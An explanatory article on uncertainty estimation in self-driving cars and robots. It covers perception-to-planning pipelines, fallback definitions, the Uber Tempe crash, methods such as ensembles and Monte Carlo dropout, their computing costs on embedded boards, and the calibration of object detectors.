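# Why self-driving cars, robots and industrial controllers seldom act on their neural networks' uncertainty

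## Sensing, planning and fallback in machines that act on the world

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and automated chemical plants are examples. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes the loop as five layers. Perception collects data from sensors, communication moves the data between components, computation estimates the state of the world, control chooses a response, and actuation carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. Uncertainty in one layer carries into the next, so a noisy measurement can lead to a wrong movement.

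Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to example data, now handle much of the perception in these machines and some of the control. A network can also estimate how wrong its answer may be, and many researchers have tried to make such estimates accurate. Yet as far as the public record shows, machines in commercial use seldom slow down, stop or call for help because of these estimates. The record is thin because companies keep most of their software secret.

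### From a camera frame to the brakes

A self-driving car is on a city street at dusk. Ahead, a pedestrian is standing between two parked vans, and the nearer van hides her up to the chest. The car's camera records a frame. In the classic design, five modules process the frame in turn.

A detector, usually a neural network, finds the objects in the frame and gives each one a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle", and a number between 0 and 1. Say the woman gets "pedestrian, 0.55". The tracker matches her box with boxes from earlier frames and combines them into one object with a position, a speed and a heading. Many trackers are recursive Bayesian filters, which correct a running estimate with each new measurement. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that such filters also produce a covariance, a table of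 numbers for how far off the position and speed may be.

The predictor uses the track and the class to forecast where the woman may go in the next few seconds. Trajectron++, a well-known research model, outputs a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of possible futures, each with a probability and an ellipse of likely positions around every future point. For the woman, it might give "stays put" a probability of 0.8 and "steps into the road" 0.2. The planner then compares candidate paths for the car. In the driving software that *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) examines, the planner scores each path against the forecast futures, the destination and the lane map, and picks the one with the best score. The controller refines that path and turns it into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle repeats with the next camera frame.

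Some newer cars avoid these hand-overs by using end-to-end systems, which train perception, prediction and planning jointly (*SUPER-AD*, 2025). *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes intermediate designs, in which some predictors receive the perception network's internal features directly and others skip the tracker. Those features may retain information about uncertainty, but Ivanovic and colleagues object that it is then only implicit, and an engineer can hardly inspect it or trace its effects.

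### Terms for uncertainty and for stopping

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how wrong a particular output may be. It can be a probability (0.2 that the woman steps out), a variance (her position, give or take half a metre) or a set of possible answers (pedestrian or cyclist). The 0.55 on the detector's box is a confidence score, which behaves as a probability only if about 55% of all boxes that score 0.55 contain what the label says. The actual percentage can be very different from the score.

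Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. At dusk little light reaches the sensor, and the van hides the woman's legs, so the frame lacks information that more training images would not supply. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the woman is carrying a cello and the training set had no pictures of people with cellos, adding some would help. The boundary between the two depends on what the designers know. Khan and colleagues count variable weather as aleatoric, but as epistemic where engineers modelled it poorly or tested it too little.

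A runtime monitor is software that watches a running system and raises an alarm when something appears wrong. For example, it could raise an alarm if the system's label for the woman changes four times in a second, which requires no uncertainty estimate from the network.

Fallback is the behaviour a system switches to when there is reason to distrust normal operation. For the car at dusk, it might mean pulling over or asking a human to drive. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible human operator as the fallback, which a driverless car lacks. The car has to reach a minimal risk condition instead. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The examples in proposed UN guidance,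 which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

The operational design domain is the set of road, weather, speed and location conditions that engineers designed the system to handle. If the car's domain ends at sunset, the car should begin stopping before the woman comes into view, however high the score the network gives her.

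Together, these last terms do not cover the dusk scene. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European taxonomy of the field, links fallback to either a system failure that affects driving or an exit from the operational design domain. Suppose the domain includes dusk, the camera works and the street is on the map. A detector that outputs 0.55 has not failed in any ordinary sense, so an engineer could follow the definition exactly and never build a fallback that starts because a network is uncertain. The EU regulation has a broader term, "control strategy", which includes temporary restrictions such as a lower top speed in response to bad weather or an imminent collision.

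### Four degrees of use

Software can treat an uncertainty estimate in four ways.

- It never computes one. The detector outputs a box and the word "pedestrian", and that is all.
- It computes one and discards it. Ivanovic and colleagues describe the typical interface between perception and prediction as carrying only the most likely state of each object. The half-metre of doubt about the woman's position exists inside the tracker and goes no further.
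- It filters or weights data inside the pipeline. A tracker can lean less on a noisy measurement, and a detector can drop boxes with low scores.
- It changes what the machine does. The car slows down, gives the vans a wider berth, stops, or calls a remote operator.

Filtering detections by confidence can make a car less cautious. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the box around the woman, but at 0.6 the software deletes it, so the planner treats the kerb as empty and the car keeps its speed.

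A small example of uncertainty that does change behaviour is the racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which adjusts its speed to how unsure its network is about the next turn. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, get a similar effect from geometry. Their planner takes the forecast position of another vehicle, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and draws the ellipse

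$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le \beta,$$

where the value of $\beta$ makes the true position $y$ fall inside with a chosen probability $p$. It then enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps the car's centre outside the result. For $p = 0.95$, $\beta$ is 5.99, so if the error is equal in all directions the ellipse is a circle with a radius of about 2.45 standard deviations. Apply that to the woman at the kerb: a standard deviation of 0.3 metres adds about 0.7 metres of clearance, and one of a full metre adds almost 2.5.

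The gap between research and practice is mainly in letting uncertainty estimates affect what the machine does. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* says these estimates are mostly used as a diagnostic metric and are rarely part of control or planning. Shah and colleagues write that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing uncertainty. Both are passing remarks by researchers. Shah and colleagues cite two earlier research papers for theirs, not an inspection of vehicles, so it is weak evidence about any particular company's cars.

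### The argument for passing uncertainty on

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued for using uncertainty estimates throughout a vehicle's software. Each module works on the output of the one before, so errors accumulate, and the result can be disastrous even if every module meets its own error tolerance. They therefore proposed that each module accept the uncertainty of its input and pass on the uncertainty of its output, so that the software that makes the driving decision can weigh plausible mistakes in earlier modules.

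McAllister and colleagues imagine an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of an automated one. The automated car's perception system detects the other car but misses its indicator and the fact that it is in the turning lane. If the system passes on only its best guess, the predictor has no basis for predicting a turn. If it passes on probabilities, the predictor can compute some chance of a blocked road, and the vehicle reacts. This good outcome is assumed as part of the example. They also cite a real case, the first death in a car with an assisted driving system. By their account, the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the error spread to motion planning.

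A better-documented chain of errors came a year later, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds or so, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and a bicycle, with several other changes in between. At each change it ignored her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay still or, at other moments, move along the neighbouring lane. It first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber attributed to concern about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before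 the crash.

This is the kind of accumulation that McAllister and colleagues had warned about, and a label that keeps changing is a clear sign of uncertainty. Still, it is not clear that passing on probabilities would have saved her. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian, so probabilities spread over "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" might well have left out "pedestrian". Uber later fixed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes, which does not require an uncertainty estimate.

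Shah, McAllister and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They compared two predictors using the same planner. One was Trajectron++, and the other was HAICU, a variant that also takes in the probability of each class an agent might belong to. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) introduced HAICU and warned that passing on only the most likely class can end in disaster. The simulated car drove through scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark in closed loop, meaning that the consequences of each move carried over into the next. As a crude baseline, the researchers also predicted that everyone would keep a constant velocity.

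| Overall driving score (higher is better) | Looking 3 s ahead | Looking 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

At eight seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is far outside the standard errors of about 0.05, but its lead over constant velocity is not. A larger problem is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so although HAICU had learned from data that did, it had no class uncertainty to pass on during these drives. Shah and colleagues attribute its success to better forecast distributions, which is plausible, but better forecasts are not the same as uncertainty passed down the chain. In a separate run, they shrank HAICU's stated covariances to a third. The planner drove further but with less margin, and the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. The score did not fall with it, and its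 rise from 0.73 to 0.77 was within the noise.

The argument therefore depends on several conditions that McAllister and colleagues leave open. They call accurate uncertainty estimates imperative, but warn that existing approximations can understate a model's uncertainty. If perception is wrong but confident, there is no useful uncertainty to pass on. The estimates also have to arrive in time. Perception could send the predictor many samples of what it might have seen, but they consider this of limited use in real-time systems, and they describe the choice of a compact representation as an open problem.

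Even a timely and accurate uncertainty estimate does nothing unless the next module responds to it, and supplying the estimate as an extra input is not enough. When Ivanovic and colleagues fed the tracker's covariance to a predictor, the uncertainty of its forecasts did not change. This is because the usual training objective rewards a predictor for the probability it places on the path the object actually took, and that reward is greatest for an infinitely narrow forecast centred on the path. Training therefore encourages overconfidence whatever the covariance is. Ivanovic and colleagues had to add a penalty for the distance between the forecast and the tracker's own distribution. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, reports that most predictors are also trained on clean, corrected tracks, which lack the errors that a real tracker makes.

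The car then needs a better action to take. McAllister and colleagues expect a vehicle to act more cautiously when uncertainty is high, but they concede that a vehicle that only minimised the chance of collision would never move. Somebody has to decide how much delay a given amount of uncertainty justifies, and whether slowing down or stopping is safer than continuing at that spot on the road.

In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the 2017 argument's unstated premise that uncertainty in perception is a good guide to when the car should behave differently. A detector may be very unsure about an object far down the road that has no bearing on the car's path. Their system decides when a car should consult a slower, more capable model in the cloud. It builds several plausible versions of the scene, runs the planner on each, and consults the cloud model only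 if the answer is expected to improve the plan. In the CARLA driving simulator, it made half as many unnecessary requests as a fixed schedule, and the car reached its destination more often. On this view, the woman between the vans matters because the best plan with her in the road differs from the best plan without her, and a score of 0.55 does not show whether the plans differ. Chen and colleagues add that confident outputs close to the car's path can also be unsafe, and a rule triggered only by high uncertainty would miss them.

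## How neural networks estimate their uncertainty, and the computing cost

The 0.55 on the pedestrian's box is an uncertainty estimate that takes no extra computation, because the detector has to compute it anyway to choose a label. Most better estimates require changing the network or running it several times, and the extra computation is an obvious reason to leave them out.

### Scores and variances

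A classifier ends in one raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$q_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The network's raw scores for the woman between the vans might be 1.0 for "pedestrian", 0.5 for "bicycle" and −0.55 for "background", which give final scores of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If the training set contains many dim, half-hidden figures with differing labels, the network learns to spread its scores over those labels, so the scores reflect some aleatoric uncertainty. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) calls them only partial estimates of it. They are not designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A picture of something absent from the training set still gets scores that add up to 1, and one of them may be 0.99.

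The score also concerns only the label. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, a paper with several Mercedes-Benz authors, point out that a detector can attach high confidence to a box in the wrong place. To get a number for position, engineers add a second output, or head, so that the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. They train both with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Without its constants, each training example adds this term to the loss:

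$$\ell=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2$$

The training data contain the true position $y$ but no true variance, so the network has to learn the variance through the loss. Suppose the network misplaces the woman by half a metre. Her term in the loss is about −0.4 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.5 metres, 20.4 if it is an overconfident 0.1 metres, and 1.4 if it is a very wide 2 metres. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Since the network cannot predict its error on a single image, it learns the typical squared error for images of that kind. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) adds such heads to 3D object detectors for driving, to predict the centre and size of each box, and uses a similar loss for the box's heading.

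### Several runs

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same frame through the network many times. Each run uses a different random part of the network, so the outputs differ. Their average is the prediction, and their spread estimates epistemic uncertainty.

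The method is easy to add to an existing network. In *Defensive Perception* (2023), Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, three engineers at the car-parts supplier ZF, inserted dropout layers into a network that they had already trained. But the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). On medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that additional runs of the network brought diminishing returns only beyond 20 to 30 runs.

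A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Training takes each to a different solution of similar accuracy. They tend to agree on inputs like the training data, but nothing has forced them to agree elsewhere. If network $i$ of $M$ outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

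$$\sigma_*^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The average variance is the aleatoric estimate and the disagreement between the networks' means is the epistemic one. Suppose five networks estimate how far the woman is from the car's path, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which is a variance of 0.09. If their means are 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 metres, the disagreement adds 0.016 to the variance. If she is carrying her cello and the means are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 metres, it adds 0.32, and the total standard deviation nearly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.64 metres. The same formula works for dropout runs of a network with a variance head.

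For labels, entropy replaces variance as the measure of uncertainty. It measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. With two classes, it ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 bit for an even split. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. If four networks all give "pedestrian" and "bicycle" 0.5 each, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) compares this to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. If two networks give "pedestrian" 0.99 and two give "bicycle" 0.99, the total is still 1 bit because the average is an even split, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic.

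### A single run

Other methods run one network once and examine its features, the numbers it computes just before the output. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes two of them. DUQ learns a centre $e_c$ for each class and replaces the softmax with a measure of closeness to it:

$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features, $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ now sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. A frame far from every centre gets a low value for every class, which indicates high epistemic uncertainty. DDU keeps the softmax to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and it treats a new frame as unfamiliar if the frame's features fall in a region of low density.

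DUQ and DDU both need features that preserve the distance between inputs. An ordinary network may map a carnival float onto the same features as a delivery van, and then no distance measure can separate them. Researchers call this feature collapse. DUQ counters it with a penalty during training, and DDU with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input.

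Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. In a common version, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. Then

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

where $p_k$ is the expected probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the epistemic estimate. With evidence of 1 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "bicycle", both get a probability of 0.5 and $u$ is 0.5. With 99 for each, the probabilities are the same but $u$ falls to 0.01: the network has plenty of evidence that such images are ambiguous.

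| Method | Kind of uncertainty | Change to the network | Runs per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Aleatoric, in part | None | 1 |
| Mean and variance | Aleatoric | Extra head, new loss, retraining | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic | Dropout layers that stay on in use | About 5 to 30 |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic, and aleatoric if each network outputs a distribution | None, but several trainings | Usually 5 |
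| Feature distance or density | Epistemic | Constraint on the features, usually retraining | 1 |
| Evidential outputs | Both | New outputs and loss, retraining | 1 |

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Splitting total uncertainty into two parts with a formula does not guarantee that each part measures what it is named for. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that allow a split, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.78 or more (1 means an identical ranking). Some correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the paper estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

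*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with more favorable results. The researchers took the inputs of 13 real data tables and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainties. The correct aleatoric and epistemic values had a correlation of 0.42. The estimates from a deep ensemble (0.36) and dropout (0.50) came close to this. But low correlation between two estimates does not make either of them accurate. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty (including the model's own systematic error) ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the evidential network was among the two worst.

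Systematic error is a weak point of the whole approach. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a curve that wiggles sharply on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to fit the wiggles, and their variance heads predicted a larger variance to cover the error, so the aleatoric estimate was high where there was hardly any noise. Because all the networks made much the same mistake, their predictions differed little and the epistemic estimate stayed low. An engineer relying on these estimates would attribute the error to sensor noise, although a better model could fix it.

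Uncertainty is harder to estimate for images than for tabular data. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on three medical datasets, and ensembles did best. With the other methods, success at spotting unfamiliar images depended partly on how the network modelled aleatoric uncertainty, which should not happen if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are separate. The epistemic estimates were also often far smaller than the aleatoric ones, because repeated runs of the network gave nearly the same prediction.

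None of these tests involved a driving system, but they give little reason to build one that relies on cleanly separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A planner that only decides whether to slow down can use the total uncertainty. The separation matters when the right response depends on the cause. For example, creeping forward for a better view helps if the camera image is too dark, but probably doesn't if the network never learned what a person with a cello looks like.

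### The cost in milliseconds and megabytes

Yang and colleagues call the memory use of deep ensembles impractical and the delay of repeated runs prohibitive for real-time uses such as driving. A camera at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds (ms) to process each frame, which is enough for a network that takes 20 ms. Running that network five times in sequence takes 100 ms. In that time a car at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres, compared with 0.6 metres during a single run, and the software has to skip two of every three frames.

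How much the delay matters depends on the other delays in the control loop. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delays to end-to-end driving networks. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms it completed fewer than 9%. The 80 ms that an ensemble adds in the example would be tolerable on its own, but it would leave little room for other delays.

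Published timings on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, vary widely. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) timed a classifier for birds of prey, *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed a fruit detector, and *AurigaNet* (2026) timed a network that interprets city streets. The last column multiplies each timing by five.

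| Network and board | One run | Five in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bird classifier, Orin Nano | 3.2 ms | 16 ms |
| Fruit detector, Orin Nano Super, ordinary PyTorch software | 29 ms | 145 ms |
| The same detector and board, optimised software and half precision | 6.2 ms | 31 ms |
| AurigaNet, Orin NX, full precision | About 200 ms | About 1 second |

The small classifier could run as an ensemble within one frame. The optimised fruit detector almost could, though preparing the image and cleaning up the detections takes another 7 to 9 ms. A single run of AurigaNet takes longer than one frame, and the speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times that its developers expect from lower precision would not make it fast enough. Driverless cars carry far more powerful computers, but they also run many networks at once.

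Memory is less often the obstacle than Yang and colleagues suggest, at least for small networks. AurigaNet has 9.1 million parameters. At four bytes each, five copies take up about 180 megabytes, plus working memory, on a board with 8 gigabytes. But five copies of a robot model with three billion parameters, at two bytes each, need 30 gigabytes before any of them runs.

Average run times also understate how much time engineers have to set aside. A controller needs its answer by a fixed deadline in every cycle, so they have to allow for the longest time a run could take, called its worst-case execution time. If the 20 ms network occasionally takes 28 ms, they have to reserve 140 ms for five runs in sequence. The bird classifier's 3.2 ms is a mean over 1,000 runs, so it doesn't bound the longest run. Matching up five sets of detections can also take longer at a crowded crossing than on an empty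 road. A variance head does the same arithmetic on every frame, so its extra time is much easier to bound.

### Cheaper ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to limit the extra computation is to use a method that runs the network only once. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025) compares several methods on a network that predicts how fast programs will run. A plain run took 2.0 ms and 140 MB, and an evidential version took 2.1 ms and 142 MB. A five-member ensemble took 10.5 ms and 620 MB, and dropout took 20 times as long as a plain run. In Query2Uncertainty, the density estimate uses only 256 numbers per detected object, which the detector has already computed.

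Methods that need less computing do not always give worse estimates. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, a single network with spectral normalisation and a special output layer was one of the two best methods, ahead of the ensembles. Yet DDU, which also uses spectral normalisation, came last when Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well uncertainty estimates flag corrupted photographs. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a single-run method that ranks well in one test will rank well on a new task.

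Networks can also share most of their computation. Suppose the backbone, the large part that extracts features, takes 17 of the 20 ms and the output head takes 3 ms. One backbone with five heads then takes 32 ms, just within the frame, instead of the 100 ms that five separate networks would take. GroupEnsemble uses a similar idea in detection transformers, which find objects by applying learned queries to the image features. A common training method produces several groups of queries and discards all but one after training. GroupEnsemble keeps them all, so one run yields several complete sets of detections. It performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, and a combination of the two beat deep ensembles on some measures with much less computation. Its weakness is that every group uses the same features, so an error in those features can affect all the groups without making them disagree.

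Vogt and colleagues do one dropout run on each new frame and compare the results over a short window. This removes the extra runs but assumes that the scene hardly changes. At 30 metres a second, a car moves 4 metres between the first and last of five frames, and this movement shows up as uncertainty. They therefore limit the window according to the car's speed and the frame rate.

Distillation moves the extra computation to the training stage. Engineers train an ensemble and then train a single network to reproduce its output. If the single network learns only the ensemble's average prediction, it retains the total uncertainty but can't separate noise in the data from gaps in what the ensemble has learned. To separate them, it must also learn how much the members' predictions differ. This requires training it on inputs where the members disagree, which are scarce in the data used to train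 them.

Faster hardware and software speed up all networks, and software and lower numerical precision alone cut the fruit detector's time from 29 to 6.2 ms. But developers can use the gain to run bigger networks. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It describes delay as a possible bottleneck on small on-board computers, even for a single model. Its tests used two of Nvidia's larger boards, the Jetson AGX Orin and Thor.

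The full ensemble doesn't have to run on every frame, either. In the 20 ms example, the chip is idle for 13 ms after processing each frame. The ensemble's four extra runs take 80 ms, so if the software can pause and resume them, they fit into the idle time of six frames. The car would get an ensemble estimate five times a second, about a fifth of a second late. That is too slow for reacting to a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, but fast enough for detecting that the street as a whole looks unfamiliar and slowing down.

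### How much cost explains

The computation required is a good reason not to run five full copies of a large perception network, or one copy twenty times with dropout, on every frame. For the largest robot models, it may rule out repeated runs altogether. This can explain why many machines lack the most widely recommended estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

The computation required cannot explain why software discards uncertainty estimates it has already computed. Detectors produce confidence scores anyway, and many trackers already compute a covariance. For position and speed in two dimensions, that covariance consists of ten distinct numbers per object, far less data than a camera image. A variance head needs only slightly more computation, but developers have to retrain and retest the network because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, adding an uncertainty estimate can raise or lower its accuracy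 at the main task.

Acting on an uncertainty estimate can take more computation than producing it. Chen and colleagues' system runs its planner on several versions of the scene, which multiplies the planning work no matter how little computation the perception network needs for its estimates. But a rule that lowers the speed when a variance passes a threshold needs only a comparison, so computing demands explain almost none of why systems seldom use the simplest cautious responses.

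## What a calibrated estimate promises and where the promise ends

A rule that slows the car when a score passes a threshold takes little compute, but it works only if the score reliably indicates how likely a detection is to be real. If detections scored 0.55 are real 90% of the time this week and 20% next week, no threshold suits both weeks. Poor calibration is therefore another possible reason why engineers leave uncertainty estimates unused.

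### Measuring and repairing calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence scores behave as probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence score. Nobody can check this for every $p$ with finite data, so researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by score and compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average score there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

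$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 average 0.6 and 50% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Position estimates need a slightly different check. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), which examines a detector for driving, compares stated confidence levels with observed frequencies. A range with a stated 90% chance of containing the woman's position should contain it 90% of the time.

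Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the probabilities got worse as this happened, while the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have let training continue.

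The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the $T$ that makes the labels in a held-out set of examples most probable. A $T$ above 1 makes the scores more even. With $T=2$, the "pedestrian" score of the woman between the vans falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Finding $T$ took a fraction of a second, and using it cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

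Two later studies, as summarized in *VOLTA* (2026), complicate this a little. A 2021 comparison found that some newer architectures, such as vision transformers, are both highly accurate and well calibrated. A 2019 study found that temperature scaling leaves networks less well calibrated than earlier papers had reported.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a score useful. If 70% of a detector's boxes contain real objects and it gives every box a score of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but the score doesn't help tell a pedestrian from a shadow.

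### Why detectors are harder to calibrate

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so the number of answers to check is fixed. A detector can output any number of boxes, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, and its measured calibration depends on which boxes count. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors. One had the worst calibration when all boxes scoring above the customary 0.3 counted, and the best when the cut-off was raised to 0.7.

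It is also less clear what makes a box right. Usually it must have the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5 with a labelled object, where overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Researchers then compute the ECE with precision, the share of boxes that are right, in place of accuracy. Under this rule a box with an overlap of 0.48 is simply wrong, although a planner could make good use of it. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the score with the overlap itself:

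$$\text{LaECE}_0=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|D^c_j|}{|D^c|}\,\bigl|\bar p^{\,c}_j-\overline{\text{IoU}}{}^{\,c}_j\bigr|$$

Here $D^c$ is the set of boxes of class $c$, $D^c_j$ is the subset in bin $j$, $\bar p$ is the average score, and $\overline{\text{IoU}}$ is the average overlap. A box that contains no object has an overlap of zero.

The same position error reduces overlap more for a small object than for a large one. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared pictures of people taken from drones. A box that is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically has an overlap of 0.87 if the person measures 32 by 96 pixels, but 0.30 if the person measures 4 by 12, so an error that hardly matters makes the detection of a distant person count as false. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its scores to correctness judged by overlap, its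 calibration got worse.

Calibration can also differ within a single frame. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) notes that precision may vary across the frame, which the ordinary ECE does not show. The software that removes duplicate boxes also has a large effect on calibration, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022).

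Poor calibration can still be easy to correct. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which learns a table of corrected scores that never decrease as the original score rises. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it reduced a detector's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points. When they fitted such a table on another photograph collection, Objects365, and applied it to COCO, the error was 14.2 points, which is worse than with no correction.

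### Averages can hide a bad night

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9.

| | Boxes scored 0.9 | Real objects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Night | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated at this score, yet more than half of these boxes are false at night, which causes needless braking. The consequences can be worse at low scores. If 1,000 boxes score 0.1, and 45 of the 900 daytime boxes and 55 of the 100 night boxes are real, then 100 are real and the calibration is again perfect. But a planner that ignores boxes scored 0.1 would ignore 55 real objects at night.

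Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they have enough labelled night frames and the software can detect which correction to apply. But "night" covers lit and unlit streets, wet and dry roads, and near and distant pedestrians. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and most will have few or no labelled frames.

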